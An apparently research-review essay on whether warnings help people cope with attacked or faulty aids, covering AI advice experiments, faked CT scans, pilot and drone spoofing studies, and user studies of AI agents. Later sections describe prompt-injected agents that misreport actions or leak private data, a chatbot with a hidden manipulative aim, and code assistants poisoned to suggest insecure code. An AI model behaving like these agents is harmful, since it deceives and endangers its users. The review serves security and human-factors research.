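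The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent, before returning to 90. Nobody told participants that its accuracy would change. Before starting, half of them read that the AI was very good, that it could make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The other half read the same information in a different order. They also read that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and that human intuition was a useful guide to its less obvious errors.

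The sceptical instruction did not help. The researchers measured how much the AI's advice changed each person's *d′*, the measure of how well someone tells two categories apart. Overall, the advice raised *d′* by 0.85 among people given the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 among the rest. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Correct advice raised it by about 1.4 and 1.5, a reliable difference. The instruction therefore slightly reduced the benefit of good advice without clearly protecting people from bad advice. Only one of the four experiments, a laboratory task with shapes, suggested that the instruction helped.

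Participants noticed that the advice had got worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose, and neither recovered when the advice improved. (The abstract reverses these directions, but the results and conclusion agree on them.) Yet their performance with the AI returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they went back to using its advice much as before.

Both groups in Paderborn knew that the AI could make errors, so the experiment tested whether a stronger warning works better than a mild one. This differs from Vicente and Matute's comparison, so the result is not a failed replication of their study. The mild warning might already have produced whatever benefit a warning can offer. The researchers draw a parallel with the short notices that chatbots display about possible mistakes, and cite a study in which a notice that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance.

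The tasks were different too. Vicente and Matute's participants could judge the samples well by eye, since people who never had the AI's help misjudged only 4 per cent of the critical samples in the first phase. A participant who became suspicious only had to look properly. Suspicion is much less useful to someone who can't tell what the right answer is. The Paderborn researchers aimed for tasks that were neither too easy nor too difficult, and in their pilot study of the shapes, some people made very few mistakes while a few never worked out the rules.

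### Radiologists and faked scans

An attacker who knows this will try to leave no visible traces. *CT-GAN* (2019) tested such an attack on hospital scans. The researchers trained neural networks to add lung tumours to 3D CT scans or remove them, and to make the surrounding tissue look natural. To show that an attacker could get at the scans, they hid a small computer next to a hospital's CT scanner, with the hospital's permission. Installing it took 30 seconds, and it could intercept the scans because the hospital's network did not encrypt them.

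Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first examined 80 scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99.2 per cent of the cases where the researchers had added it and missed it in 95.8 per cent of those where it had been removed. The radiologists were reliable on the untouched scans, so incompetence does not explain the result. An AI screening program that had won a million-dollar competition also found cancer in every scan with an added tumour, so it would have falsely confirmed the diagnosis for a doctor who used it as a second source.

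The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to identify what was fake in 20 more scans. The added tumours still fooled them 70 per cent of the time, and the removals 90 per cent.

Even this improvement is partly an illusion, because the radiologists also began to see tampering where there was none. In the published counts for individual places on the scans, they together identified 2 of 30 removed tumours, but also reported a removal in 5 of 23 places where nobody had removed anything. For removals, the warning seems to have made them more doubtful, and these small numbers give no sign that it helped them tell a removal from healthy tissue.

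Image generators have improved enormously since 2019, so that experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a newer test by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues. Seventeen radiologists from six countries examined X-rays, half of them genuine and half AI-generated. The researchers first asked only about the technical quality of the images, then whether anything had seemed unusual. Seven of the 17 had spotted AI-generated images, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

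Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75 per cent correctly on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58 to 92 per cent, and more experienced radiologists did no better. Overall, the radiologists still missed about one in five fakes. Half the images were real, so they must also have called roughly three in ten genuine X-rays fake.

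The warned radiologists did better in Tordjman's study than in the 2019 one, probably because Tordjman's fakes were entirely synthetic and had recognisable flaws, such as bones that were too smooth and spines that were too straight. The 2019 attack changed only a small part of a real scan. Someone who wants to alter one patient's diagnosis has more reason to use the 2019 method, and a warning helps radiologists much less against it.

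### Warnings of error and warnings of attack

Most of the successful warnings did not mention an attack. Biros and his colleagues deliberately manipulated their data but warned people about its quality. Vicente and Matute warned people about error and bias. Autrey told everyone about enemy manipulation, so she had no unwarned group for comparison. The radiologists learned that images were fake, but no separate group examined the same images without knowing this. None of these studies shows whether knowing about an attacker makes people reject more false outputs than knowing about an ordinary defect.

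A warning about an attack may be less useful than a warning about a biased or faulty system. The AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments always failed on the same kind of sample, so anyone who noticed the pattern could guard against it, but an attacker can choose different targets each time. The makers of a faulty system can also measure its error rate and tell users that 20 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, while nobody can give a comparable figure for an attack that has just started.

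People may, however, take an attack more seriously. Under a light workload, Daly's warning about information warfare roughly halved the share of recommendations that participants accepted, a larger change in reliance than any warning produced in the experiments with a simulated AI. But the warning also led participants to reject sound advice, which Vicente and Matute's participants avoided doing.

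Nobody knows how long any of these effects last. Vicente and Matute's online experiments took about 14 minutes, so they measured the reduction in carried-over bias within a few minutes of its appearance. Participants in the Paderborn experiments saw the sceptical instruction only at the start, and it had no clear benefit afterwards.

The wider research on security warnings does not fill the gap. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies of warnings about threats such as phishing emails, none of which tested whether the effect lasted or transferred to new situations. They distinguish complying with an alert, for example by closing a phishing email, from learning to recognise a similar email later without one. Most of the studies recorded only the immediate response, so they do not show whether an operator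 would still pay attention to a warning after seeing it every day for a month.

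## The case that people stop using the aid: pilots and operators under simulated attack

Some decision aids exist mainly to sound alarms. An attacker who can set off false alarms may make such an aid so disruptive that people ignore it or switch it off, even if they were trained to obey it. The best evidence of this comes from a 2020 study at the University of Oxford.

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 responded to attacks on three cockpit systems. The collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The ground-proximity system sounds an alarm when the plane is approaching terrain too fast. The landing-guidance system uses radio beams from the ground to show whether the plane is lined up with the runway and descending at the right angle.

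Each pilot made a practice flight in a simulator, then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. The pilots had volunteered for a study of cyberattacks on aircraft, but they did not know which systems the researchers would attack or when. After each flight, the experimenter asked them about their workload, their trust in the aircraft's systems and whether the attack had made the flight less safe.

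### False terrain alarms

The first false terrain alarm sounded as the plane was coming in to land, about 500 feet above the ground. Pilots normally respond by climbing steeply and trying again, although a crew that is certain of its position may carry on. Twenty of the 30 pilots aborted the landing, which they described as an automatic response. The other ten landed with the alarm sounding, and seven of them had recognised it as false.

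One false alarm was enough to change most pilots' behaviour. Of the 20 who had aborted, 11 switched the system off before landing on their second attempt, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and only one aborted again. That pilot then switched the system off too, which brought the total to 12. (One sentence in the paper implies that 18 switched it off, but this does not match the count of what pilots did.)

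Afterwards, 29 of the 30 participants reported at least some distrust. Twelve switched the system off and the other 18 left it on but ignored it, so counting only the 12 would understate how far reliance fell.

### Phantom aircraft

In the attack on the collision-avoidance system, up to ten fake aircraft appeared to approach the plane during the flight. Pilots must follow the system's instructions within seconds, and all but one did so for as long as the system kept issuing them.

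Pilots can switch the system to a reduced setting, which announces nearby traffic without telling them what to do, or turn it off. On average, pilots obeyed about 4.5 instructions before reducing it, slightly more than the three or four the researchers had predicted. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had the system on the reduced setting, 11 had it off, and four had left it fully on.

Most pilots had worked out that the aircraft were not real. The intruders moved strangely, air traffic control could not see them, and there were far too many. Some pilots said they received at most one such instruction a year, which would be about one in every 1,400 half-hour flights for someone who flies 700 hours a year.

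Smith and his colleagues did not record when each pilot stopped believing the instructions, so some may have obeyed the first few because they thought the danger was real. The evidence is clearer for three of the four who left the system fully on. They thought the instructions were false but kept following them because they considered it too risky to reduce the setting. The fourth did not know that the simulator allowed the setting to be reduced. The three would count as distrustful on a questionnaire even though a log of their actions would show complete reliance.

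Six other pilots changed altitude or course on their own initiative to escape the phantom traffic, and two turned back to the departure airport. Pilots pointed out that no checklist covers false collision warnings, which may be why they responded so differently.

### A false path to the runway

The landing-guidance attack set off no alarm. It moved the descent path about two kilometres along the runway, so a pilot who followed it would be about 350 feet too high. Most pilots noticed only when they came out of the cloud and saw that the lights beside the runway did not match the guidance. Twenty-six aborted the landing, at an average height of 930 feet, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to correct their path and land.

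None of the 26 used the false descent path to land. Eight kept the part of the system that lines the plane up with the runway, having worked out that only the descent guidance was wrong. The others gave up the whole system. Nine used satellite navigation instead, six landed by eye, two asked air traffic control to guide them by radar, and one used another radio beacon.

Seven of the 30 pilots said the attack had not affected their trust in their systems. Only four pilots landed on the first attempt, so at least three of these seven had abandoned the descent guidance without reporting any loss of trust. Some pilots had correctly concluded that the fault was on the ground and saw no reason to distrust the aircraft. The interview question was about "your systems" in general, so the answers don't separate trust in the plane from trust in the signal it was receiving.

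| | Terrain alarms | Phantom aircraft | False descent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial response | 20 of 30 aborted the landing | 29 of 30 followed the instructions | 26 of 30 aborted the landing |
| Later response | 12 switched the system off, 18 landed with the alarm sounding | 11 switched it off, 15 reduced it | 26 landed by other means |
| At least some distrust | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| Much distrust | 10 | 19 | 5 |
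| Thought the flight was less safe | 14 | 28 | 19 |

The phantom aircraft reduced the pilots' trust the most, yet they kept obeying the collision-avoidance system for longest, even though they had good reason to doubt it. Training probably explains much of this. Pilots have to follow a collision instruction, but they have some discretion over a terrain alarm when they are sure where they are.

### The safety system they lost

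Obeying false instructions was also dangerous, because repeated steep climbs and descents could injure passengers who were not wearing seat belts or bring the plane too close to real traffic. Pilots who reduced or disabled the collision-avoidance system said they were weighing its protection against the distraction and extra work. Their choice was therefore reasonable, but they could not turn off the false warnings and keep the real ones. An attacker might want pilots to turn the system off, since it would then not warn them about a real aircraft.

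The danger of switching off the ground-proximity system depends on the circumstances. Most of the pilots who did so said they were sure of their position, and the land around the airport was fairly flat. Over mountains or in fog, switching it off could remove the last warning before a crash.

The reduced setting for collision avoidance was a compromise, because pilots still heard about nearby traffic. The eight pilots who kept half of the landing guidance did even better, because they discarded only the false part. That required diagnosing the problem, which many of the others could not do precisely enough.

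### How much the Oxford study can show

Smith and his colleagues had no comparison group. Every pilot knew the study was about cyberattacks, so nobody can tell whether unwarned pilots would have obeyed for longer. The researchers thought this knowledge probably made the pilots more alert than a crew on an ordinary flight. It may also have made them more willing to blame the equipment and switch it off.

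The study also did not include ordinary faults that produced the same false alarms. Most pilots handled the attacks as they would a malfunction, and a broken sensor that kept sounding the terrain alarm might have led just as many to disable it. The results show what people do when an aid behaves absurdly, but not whether it matters to them that an attacker is responsible. Experiments on car drivers address that question more directly.

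The attacks also came in the same order for everyone. If that order matched the interview questions, the pilots faced the false descent path first, then the phantom aircraft and finally the terrain alarms. In that case, having already experienced two attacks may have made them quicker to switch off the ground-proximity system. It also makes it more striking that two-thirds still aborted the landing at the first terrain alarm.

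Repeated alarms are also unusually easy to notice. Each phantom aircraft gave the pilots more evidence that something was wrong, whereas the officers in Fields's second experiment could discover a false label only by shooting down a friendly plane. The pilots could also fly without the aid, using air traffic control, charts, other instruments and often the view from the window, while Fields's officers had no other way to tell friend from enemy. This difference could explain why the pilots abandoned their systems while the officers' confidence hardly changed.

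The simulator ran on two gaming computers, and each pilot flew without a second crew member, although the experimenter pressed buttons on request. Only four of the 30 said the set-up had not limited them. After each attack, at least 27 still said they would have done the same in a real aircraft. They were answering the person who ran the experiment, which may have encouraged them to agree.

### Pilots with and without a warning

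An earlier experiment in Munich makes some of the missing comparisons. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, 2018) told 22 pilots they were taking part in research on cockpit design. The pilots had to fly towards a radio beacon and turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. For half of them, the needle pointing to the beacon swung round while they were still eight miles away, as if they had already passed it.

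Every pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, an air traffic controller said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack", but did not say which instrument might be affected. The controller also prohibited further radio contact, so the pilots could not ask for details. The warning was false for the pilots whose needle worked normally.

The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the pilot turned too early:

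| | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| False needle signal | 3 of 10 wrong | 6 of 10 wrong |
| Normal needle signal | 3 of 11 wrong | 0 of 11 wrong |

When the needle gave a false reading, the warning halved the number of wrong decisions, but with so few pilots this could easily be chance. When the needle was working, the warning seemed to confuse three pilots who had made the correct turn without it. Overall, six of the 21 pilots in the analysis made the wrong decision with the warning and six without it.

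The warning had no overall effect on pilots' scores on the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. Unwarned pilots averaged 5.5 out of 7 with a working needle and 3.9 with a false one. The warning did change where pilots looked. With a working needle, unwarned pilots spent about 60 per cent of their viewing time on the basic flight instruments, compared with 39 per cent for warned pilots. Gontar and his colleagues concluded that the warned pilots were checking other instruments to rule out an attack. If so, a warning can make pilots check more without lowering the trust they report.

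The pilots who saw the false needle signal had flown about 6,100 hours on average, while the other group had flown only about 950. Some of the difference in trust between the groups may therefore reflect experience. The comparison between warned and unwarned flights is more reliable because the same pilots flew both.

Most pilots who saw the false signal without a warning believed it. The signal appeared once, looked like normal behaviour for the instrument and set off no alarm. These pilots relied on the instrument too much, the opposite of what happened with the repeated alarms in Oxford.

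### Attacks that look like normal information

*What the Hack Happened to the Flight Deck* (Buch, Geister and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper, reports a similar problem in trials by the German Aerospace Center for the European Aviation Safety Agency. Airline pilots flew seven simulated flights from Munich to Hanover in a replica A320 cockpit. The researchers had given them a false explanation of the study, and none of them attributed what happened to a cyberattack.

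Before take-off, each crew received a falsified message about how weight was distributed in the aircraft. Crews on six of the seven flights accepted it and entered the new values. As a result, they set the plane's controls to push the nose up instead of down, and the nose began to rise too early during take-off. Pilots often receive several such updates before a flight, so they had little reason to suspect this one. The pilots said afterwards that they would have looked into such a large change on a real flight.

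On six flights, the researchers also altered the navigation database so that the plane's descent path would reach the ground about half a nautical mile before the runway. Five crews discovered the problem by comparing their altitude with the chart, a routine check. The sixth skipped this check and aborted the landing only when it reached the minimum permitted height and could not see the runway.

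These crews checked the information without suspecting an attack. They could compare the altitude with a chart and were in the habit of doing so, but they had no equally quick check for the weight message. Seven flights are too few for reliable percentages, and a member of the simulator staff usually acted as co-pilot. Still, the trials suggest that a routine check can protect people who have received no warning.

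Student pilots did worse when the false information concerned their position and speed. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 students at a Florida aviation university through three simulated attacks. One directed them towards the wrong airport, one directed them towards the wrong runway, and one made their speed appear to drop to zero after take-off. In every case, the students first assumed that an instrument had failed.

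Some pilots reacted to the false speed in ways that would have been dangerous on a real flight, such as diving to regain speed they had never lost. They thought something was wrong with the flight only because they believed the false reading, and acting on an incorrect diagnosis can be as dangerous as suspecting nothing.

The least experienced students relied too much on GPS, even though they reported no more confidence in it than the others did. If anything, the most experienced students reported the most confidence. Here too, stated trust was a poor guide to reliance. But a single analyst judged who relied too much, using an unvalidated yes-or-no code, and the researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

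Durieux and her colleagues also report that experienced students responded faster than beginners, in 42 seconds on average against 52. Their test statistic, *F* = 221.90, seems far too large for such a modest difference. Comparing the numbers used to label the three experience levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average response times, as if they were two groups of measurements, gives exactly this figure. The test would then show only that the response times are larger numbers than the experience levels. Experience may well have helped, but this calculation is not evidence that it did.

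### Judging one drone at a time

In experiments at Duke University in North Carolina, 36 participants, half of them with little experience of video games, each supervised three simulated drones in one session and six in another. They had to send the drones to targets, avoid hazards and count road intersections through the drones' cameras.

Occasionally, an attacker falsified a drone's GPS position and sent it off course. Between 10 and 20 seconds later, the participant received a notice that this particular drone might have been hacked. Seven of the 15 notices each participant received were false. The participant could compare the view from the drone's camera with its reported position on the map, then either let the drone continue or take control and send it home.

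Participants identified 78 per cent of the hacked drones and wrongly judged 16 per cent of the unhacked ones to be hacked. This gives a *d′* of about 1.8, so they told the two apart fairly well. About 85 per cent of the drones they judged to be hacked really were. Participants did this without extensive training and while doing several other tasks.

The check worked best when the scenery was distinctive. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) analysed 641 attempts to check a drone's location. Participants compared road patterns in 59 per cent of them, and were wrong in 15 per cent of those attempts. Error rates were slightly higher when they used terrain (20 per cent) or landmarks (19 per cent). *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) modelled the sequence of participants' actions and identified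 two main strategies for detecting attacks, neither significantly better than the other.

Participants who took longer to decide tended to get fewer decisions right, with a correlation of −0.375. Hurrying would not necessarily have helped them, because difficult cases or a lack of skill could cause both slower decisions and more errors.

These results suggest that people need not abandon a whole system after an attack if they know which output is in doubt and can check it quickly. The Oxford pilots who kept half of the landing guidance did something similar without a specific warning. But participants in the Duke experiments made a series of separate decisions, each about a single drone, so the experiments were unlikely to show whether people would lose patience and give up on the whole fleet. Every participant also received the notices, so the experiments do not show how many attacks people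 would have noticed without them.

The design also assumed that the attacker could falsify a drone's position but not its video. An attacker who controlled both could make the video match the false position on the map, and comparing the two would then make that position look correct.

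## The case that warnings can reassure: compromised AI agents

The Duke participants received notices about individual drones and could check each one. Some AI agents now come with similar notices, but experiments from 2026 suggest that these can make some people trust the agent more, because they take a security notice as a sign that the system is well guarded.

### How an agent can be turned against its user

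An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks such as reading documents, searching the web or sending email. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and it can follow text in a document as if it were an instruction from its user, so an attacker can hide instructions in a CV, an email or a web page. An attacker can also plant false information in the agent's memory (the stored notes and files it consults) or tamper with a tool it uses, such as a fare-comparison service.

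*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public hacking competition, gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review. Hidden text makes the agent post a one-star review instead and report that the five-star review is online. A radar display with false labels still leaves the action to the operator, whereas this agent both takes the action and reports on it, so a user who wants to check has to look beyond the agent's report.

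*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey that found about 15,300 hidden instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses. But on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the paper found that hidden text for AI systems came mostly from projects giving instructions to their own agents. An alarm triggered by any hidden text would therefore often be false.

### Nine tasks and three notices

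In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent misleads them. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each person three of nine tasks in a simulated workplace. In one, an agent ranked job applicants and favoured a candidate whose CV contained hidden text. In another, it reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.

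The agent misled the user in every task, although one case involved an ordinary fault rather than an attacker. In that case, a booking assistant did not keep two jobs separate and copied a user's medical history from a health appointment into a flight reservation.

Each participant received one of three notices. Two were general warnings: a disclaimer shown once, at the start, and a small warning beside every reply. The third was a specific alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced a suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

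A questionnaire then asked about each task, including whether the participant had noticed "anything unusual or questionable". Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, but counted an attack as identified only if the participant also correctly described how it worked.

| | Disclaimer at the start | Reminder beside each reply | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed something odd | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
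| Identified the attack | 2.7% | In between | 17.2% |
| Group size given in the methods | 101 | 103 | 99 |
| Group size given in the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |

The stronger notices seem to have helped, but people who had to dismiss an alert about a suspicious output still reported nothing odd three times out of four.

### Where the alert made a difference

The alert helped much more with some tasks than with others. These are the shares who noticed something odd in the four tasks for which Li and colleagues discuss the difference:

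| Task | What the agent did wrong | Disclaimer | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | Used an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Made up citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | Added $10 to one company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent private data to the attacker | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Anyone can reread a letter or look up a citation, but reviewing travel plans or a series of emails takes longer. Their explanation fits the earlier studies of altered data, in which suspicion helped people who could judge the answer themselves.

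However, the tasks differed in more than effort. The odd spelling was in the letter itself, whereas the email agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, and someone choosing transport had to find the true fare elsewhere. In the email and transport tasks, careful reading of what remained on the screen might have revealed nothing. The experiment did not vary how easy checking was within a task, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a check that takes effort from that of one that is practically impossible.

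The samples behind the table are also small. The alert percentages are consistent with 20 people per task, so 15 per cent would be three people. The improvements for cover letters and web searches are too large to attribute to chance, but those for transport and email could be due to chance.

### What the percentages count

Li and colleagues describe randomly assigning people to three balanced groups, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The results appear to come from the unequal groups. Li and colleagues report that people noticed something odd 14.1 per cent of the time overall, which is exactly the average the unequal groups give. Balanced groups would give 17.8 per cent.

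Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. The researchers may have planned unequal groups, or they may have recruited some people later to test the stronger notices, in which case the groups could differ in ways unrelated to the notices.

The 8.6 per cent is almost certainly a share of tasks, although the abstract describes it as a share of participants. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6 per cent, since 15 would be 8.2 per cent and 16 would be 8.7. But each person did three tasks, and 47 of 549 tasks is 8.6 per cent. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues divide the participants into 85 who perceived an attack and 218 who did not. If the 85 are those who noticed something in at least one task, then 28 per cent of people noticed something during the study, a larger share than the headline figure suggests.

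On this reading, participants noticed something in 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between either notice and the disclaimer is harder to dismiss, provided the groups were otherwise alike.

The same recalculation weakens the finding that technical experts are more vulnerable. With the disclaimer, IT professionals noticed something in 6.8 per cent of tasks and everyone else in 9.6 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. In the task where an agent recommended a malicious software package, the reported rates of 0 and 8.1 per cent are consistent with none of 22 professionals and three of 37 others noticing anything.

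### More trust after a warning

At the end of the study, Li and colleagues asked participants how their trust in AI systems had changed. People who had noticed nothing often said it had increased, especially if they had received the reminder or the alert. One IT professional wrote that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Another participant felt more confident in such tools "when properly monitored".

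The monitor's existence reassured these people, who seem to have reasoned that a system with visible security must be secure. That can be sensible, since an agent with a good monitor is safer than the same agent without one. But this monitor had interrupted them because of something suspicious in front of them, and they overlooked the reason for the warning.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a related effect in a trial of software that flags risky chatbot replies. Average trust in chatbots barely changed, but it rose for five participants, four of whom credited the software's support or the absence of flags on particular replies. A warning on one reply can make unmarked replies look safer, which is reasonable only if the software catches most of the risky ones. General disclaimers have had mixed effects. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) read them as a sign of honesty, while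 explicit labels in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) slightly lowered trust.

### How well the reassurance finding holds up

Li and colleagues gave every group a notice, so their study cannot show that receiving a notice raises trust above what it would have been without one. The disclaimer group comes close to a group without a notice, because only 24 per cent of its members confirmed seeing the disclaimer, but it was still given one.

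Looking only at people who missed the attack creates a second problem. A stronger notice leads more people to spot the attack, which removes them from the comparison. If they are the more sceptical ones, the people who remain will be more trusting on average, even if the notice has reassured nobody.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people finish the study trusting AI more, whichever notice they get, and that none of these 50 spots an attack. If 10 of the others spot something under a weak notice, 50 of the remaining 90 people (56 per cent) report more trust. If 30 spot something under a strong notice, the figure is 50 of 70 (71 per cent). Among people who missed the attack, the share reporting more trust is higher under the strong notice, although neither notice changed anyone's trust. Comparing everyone who received one notice with everyone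 who received the other would avoid this effect.

Trust may also have risen because the agents were useful. One teacher in Li and colleagues' study said they used to think AI needed double-checking, "but this was just fine". In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small study, a participant who had received bad security advice from a chatbot trusted it slightly more after it gave accurate directions to a settings panel. The best evidence for reassurance is therefore the participants' comments about alerts, which show that some people reason this way but not how many.

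The order of the questions makes the result harder to interpret. The questionnaire for the cover-letter task told participants that someone had manipulated the content and asked how severe such a problem would be. The other questionnaires presumably did the same, since participants rated severity for all nine tasks. The question about trust came after all of these. Some participants may therefore have reported more trust in AI after learning that their agents had misled them, which would be more surprising than the finding Li and colleagues describe. Or they may have clicked through without reading closely, in which case their answers about trust deserve less weight.

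This disclosure, a much clearer warning than any of the three notices, also came before participants answered questions about their later tasks. It could have made them more alert, or just more willing to say that something had seemed odd. Comparing each person's first task with the other two would help show whether it did either.

### Noticing an attack and relying on the agent

The reassurance finding is based on the trust participants reported, and the main results on what they remembered noticing, so neither measures reliance. A participant could notice nothing odd about the candidate the agent recommended and still choose someone else, or find a fare suspicious and book it anyway. The simulated workplace recorded what participants did, but Li and colleagues do not use those records to report how often people acted on the corrupted outputs.

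The researchers do describe an "awareness-action gap", meaning that people recognise a risk without behaving more safely. Their main evidence is the medical task, whose severity participants rated at 4.33 out of 5, higher than any other, yet in which they noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks. But participants gave that rating after finishing the task and learning of the manipulation, so it shows that they considered a falsified diagnosis serious, but not whether they suspected one while working. To find such a gap, the researchers needed to identify people who were suspicious during the task and see what they did next.

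Every participant worked with agents that misbehaved, so the study has no false-alarm rate either, and it can't show whether an alert would also have led people to reject good work from a sound agent. Still, the rise in correct descriptions, from 2.7 to 17.2 per cent, suggests that the alert did more than make people say "unsure" more often.

Li and colleagues recommend simulated attacks as training, because over 90 per cent of people who noticed an attack under the two stronger notices said they would be more cautious in future. This is only a stated intention, given minutes after participants learned how the study had tricked them. The researchers also treat a question about recommending the system as a sign of well-earned trust. The questionnaire actually asked whether participants would recommend *the experiment* to raise awareness of AI safety, so someone could answer yes because the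 agents had alarmed them.

### A warning that lowered trust

A later experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), included the missing comparison group. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky choices. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, which also named the kind of pressure in that reply. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it. The other 250 people saw none of this.

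| | No notice | Notice and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Trust in its good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of its advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The warning changed both people's beliefs and their trust, and on average it did not reassure them. It lowered their stated intention to act on the advice by about half a standard deviation and their trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84.

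This does not refute Li and colleagues, because the two kinds of warning contained different information. An alert that an output looks suspicious leaves the user to find the problem. Smith, Eslami and colleagues told people that the chatbot itself was working against them and showed them the sentence where it did so, which is hard to read as proof of good security.

Their warnings were also more accurate than real ones would be, because they were based on the tactics the chatbot had to plan before writing. When the researchers had another AI system look for the tactics using only the conversation, its judgements hardly agreed with those of human readers, and two human readers agreed only moderately with each other. A real detector would miss some manipulation and flag some honest advice. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it didn't test how people respond to false warnings.

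The chatbot's hidden aim also came from the people who set it up, not from an outside attacker. The result shows what can happen when users learn that an AI system is working against them, but not whether they would react the same way if they learned that someone had just hacked an assistant they had used happily for months.

Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so they could not respond to the warning by leaving. Warned participants simply carried on with the conversation in about 40 per cent of their messages and asked for sources or proof in only 1 per cent. Smith, Eslami and colleagues suggest that the labels may act as a "protective honeypot", making people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they ought to abandon, but their experiment could not test this.

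### When the agent explains itself

Someone who doubts an agent's answer may ask it for reasons, but this is a poor check if an attacker controls the reasons too. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people 40 test questions, with an AI system's answer and explanation for each one. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

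People based their rating on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases. In those cases, they rated wrong answers 4.53 and correct ones 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and correct ones 5.76.

The near-tie holds only for the cases in which people gave the explanation as their reason. People who knew that an answer was wrong could cite their own knowledge instead, so the comparison left out many of the failed deceptions. Across all the questions, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones.

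The average also combines very different results. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 for trust and correct ones 4.98. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, where wrong answers scored 5.10 and correct ones 4.76.

Fan and colleagues also varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and format of the explanations, and included a plain version of each for comparison. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than plain ones. They usually trusted flattering or emotional explanations less than neutral ones. The researchers measured trust but not whether people acted on the answers, and they did not test a warning. Without one, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the course of the study, although three-quarters of the answers were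 wrong.

### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

Studies of programmers come closer to measuring reliance, because researchers can see whether a bad suggestion ends up in the finished code. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three short programming tasks. Ten used an assistant that wrote whole blocks of code on request, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no assistant. Without telling the developers, the researchers had poisoned both assistants by training them on bad examples so that they would suggest insecure code for these tasks.

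The table shows how many developers in each group left each weakness in their code. The numbers in brackets show how many took the weakness from the poisoned assistant. One developer without an assistant did not finish the encryption job.

| Weakness | No assistant | Line completion | Whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption method | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
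| Database open to attack | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Outsiders can run commands | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

Developers who could ask for whole blocks of code accepted the poisoned suggestion in 33 of 40 cases. This made little difference in the database job, where nearly everyone wrote insecure code anyway. The encryption results are more worrying, since most developers without an assistant found a secure method on the web. The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, and ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code, so the comparison can't separate the harm of the poisoning from the harm of using an assistant at all.

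Trust was again a poor predictor of reliance. In a separate survey by Oh and colleagues, only 12 per cent of respondents said they often trusted code from assistants that write whole blocks, while 51 per cent often or always trusted line completion. Yet developers in the laboratory accepted far more bad code from the whole-block assistant than from line completion. They tended to ask it for a first draft and check only whether the code ran.

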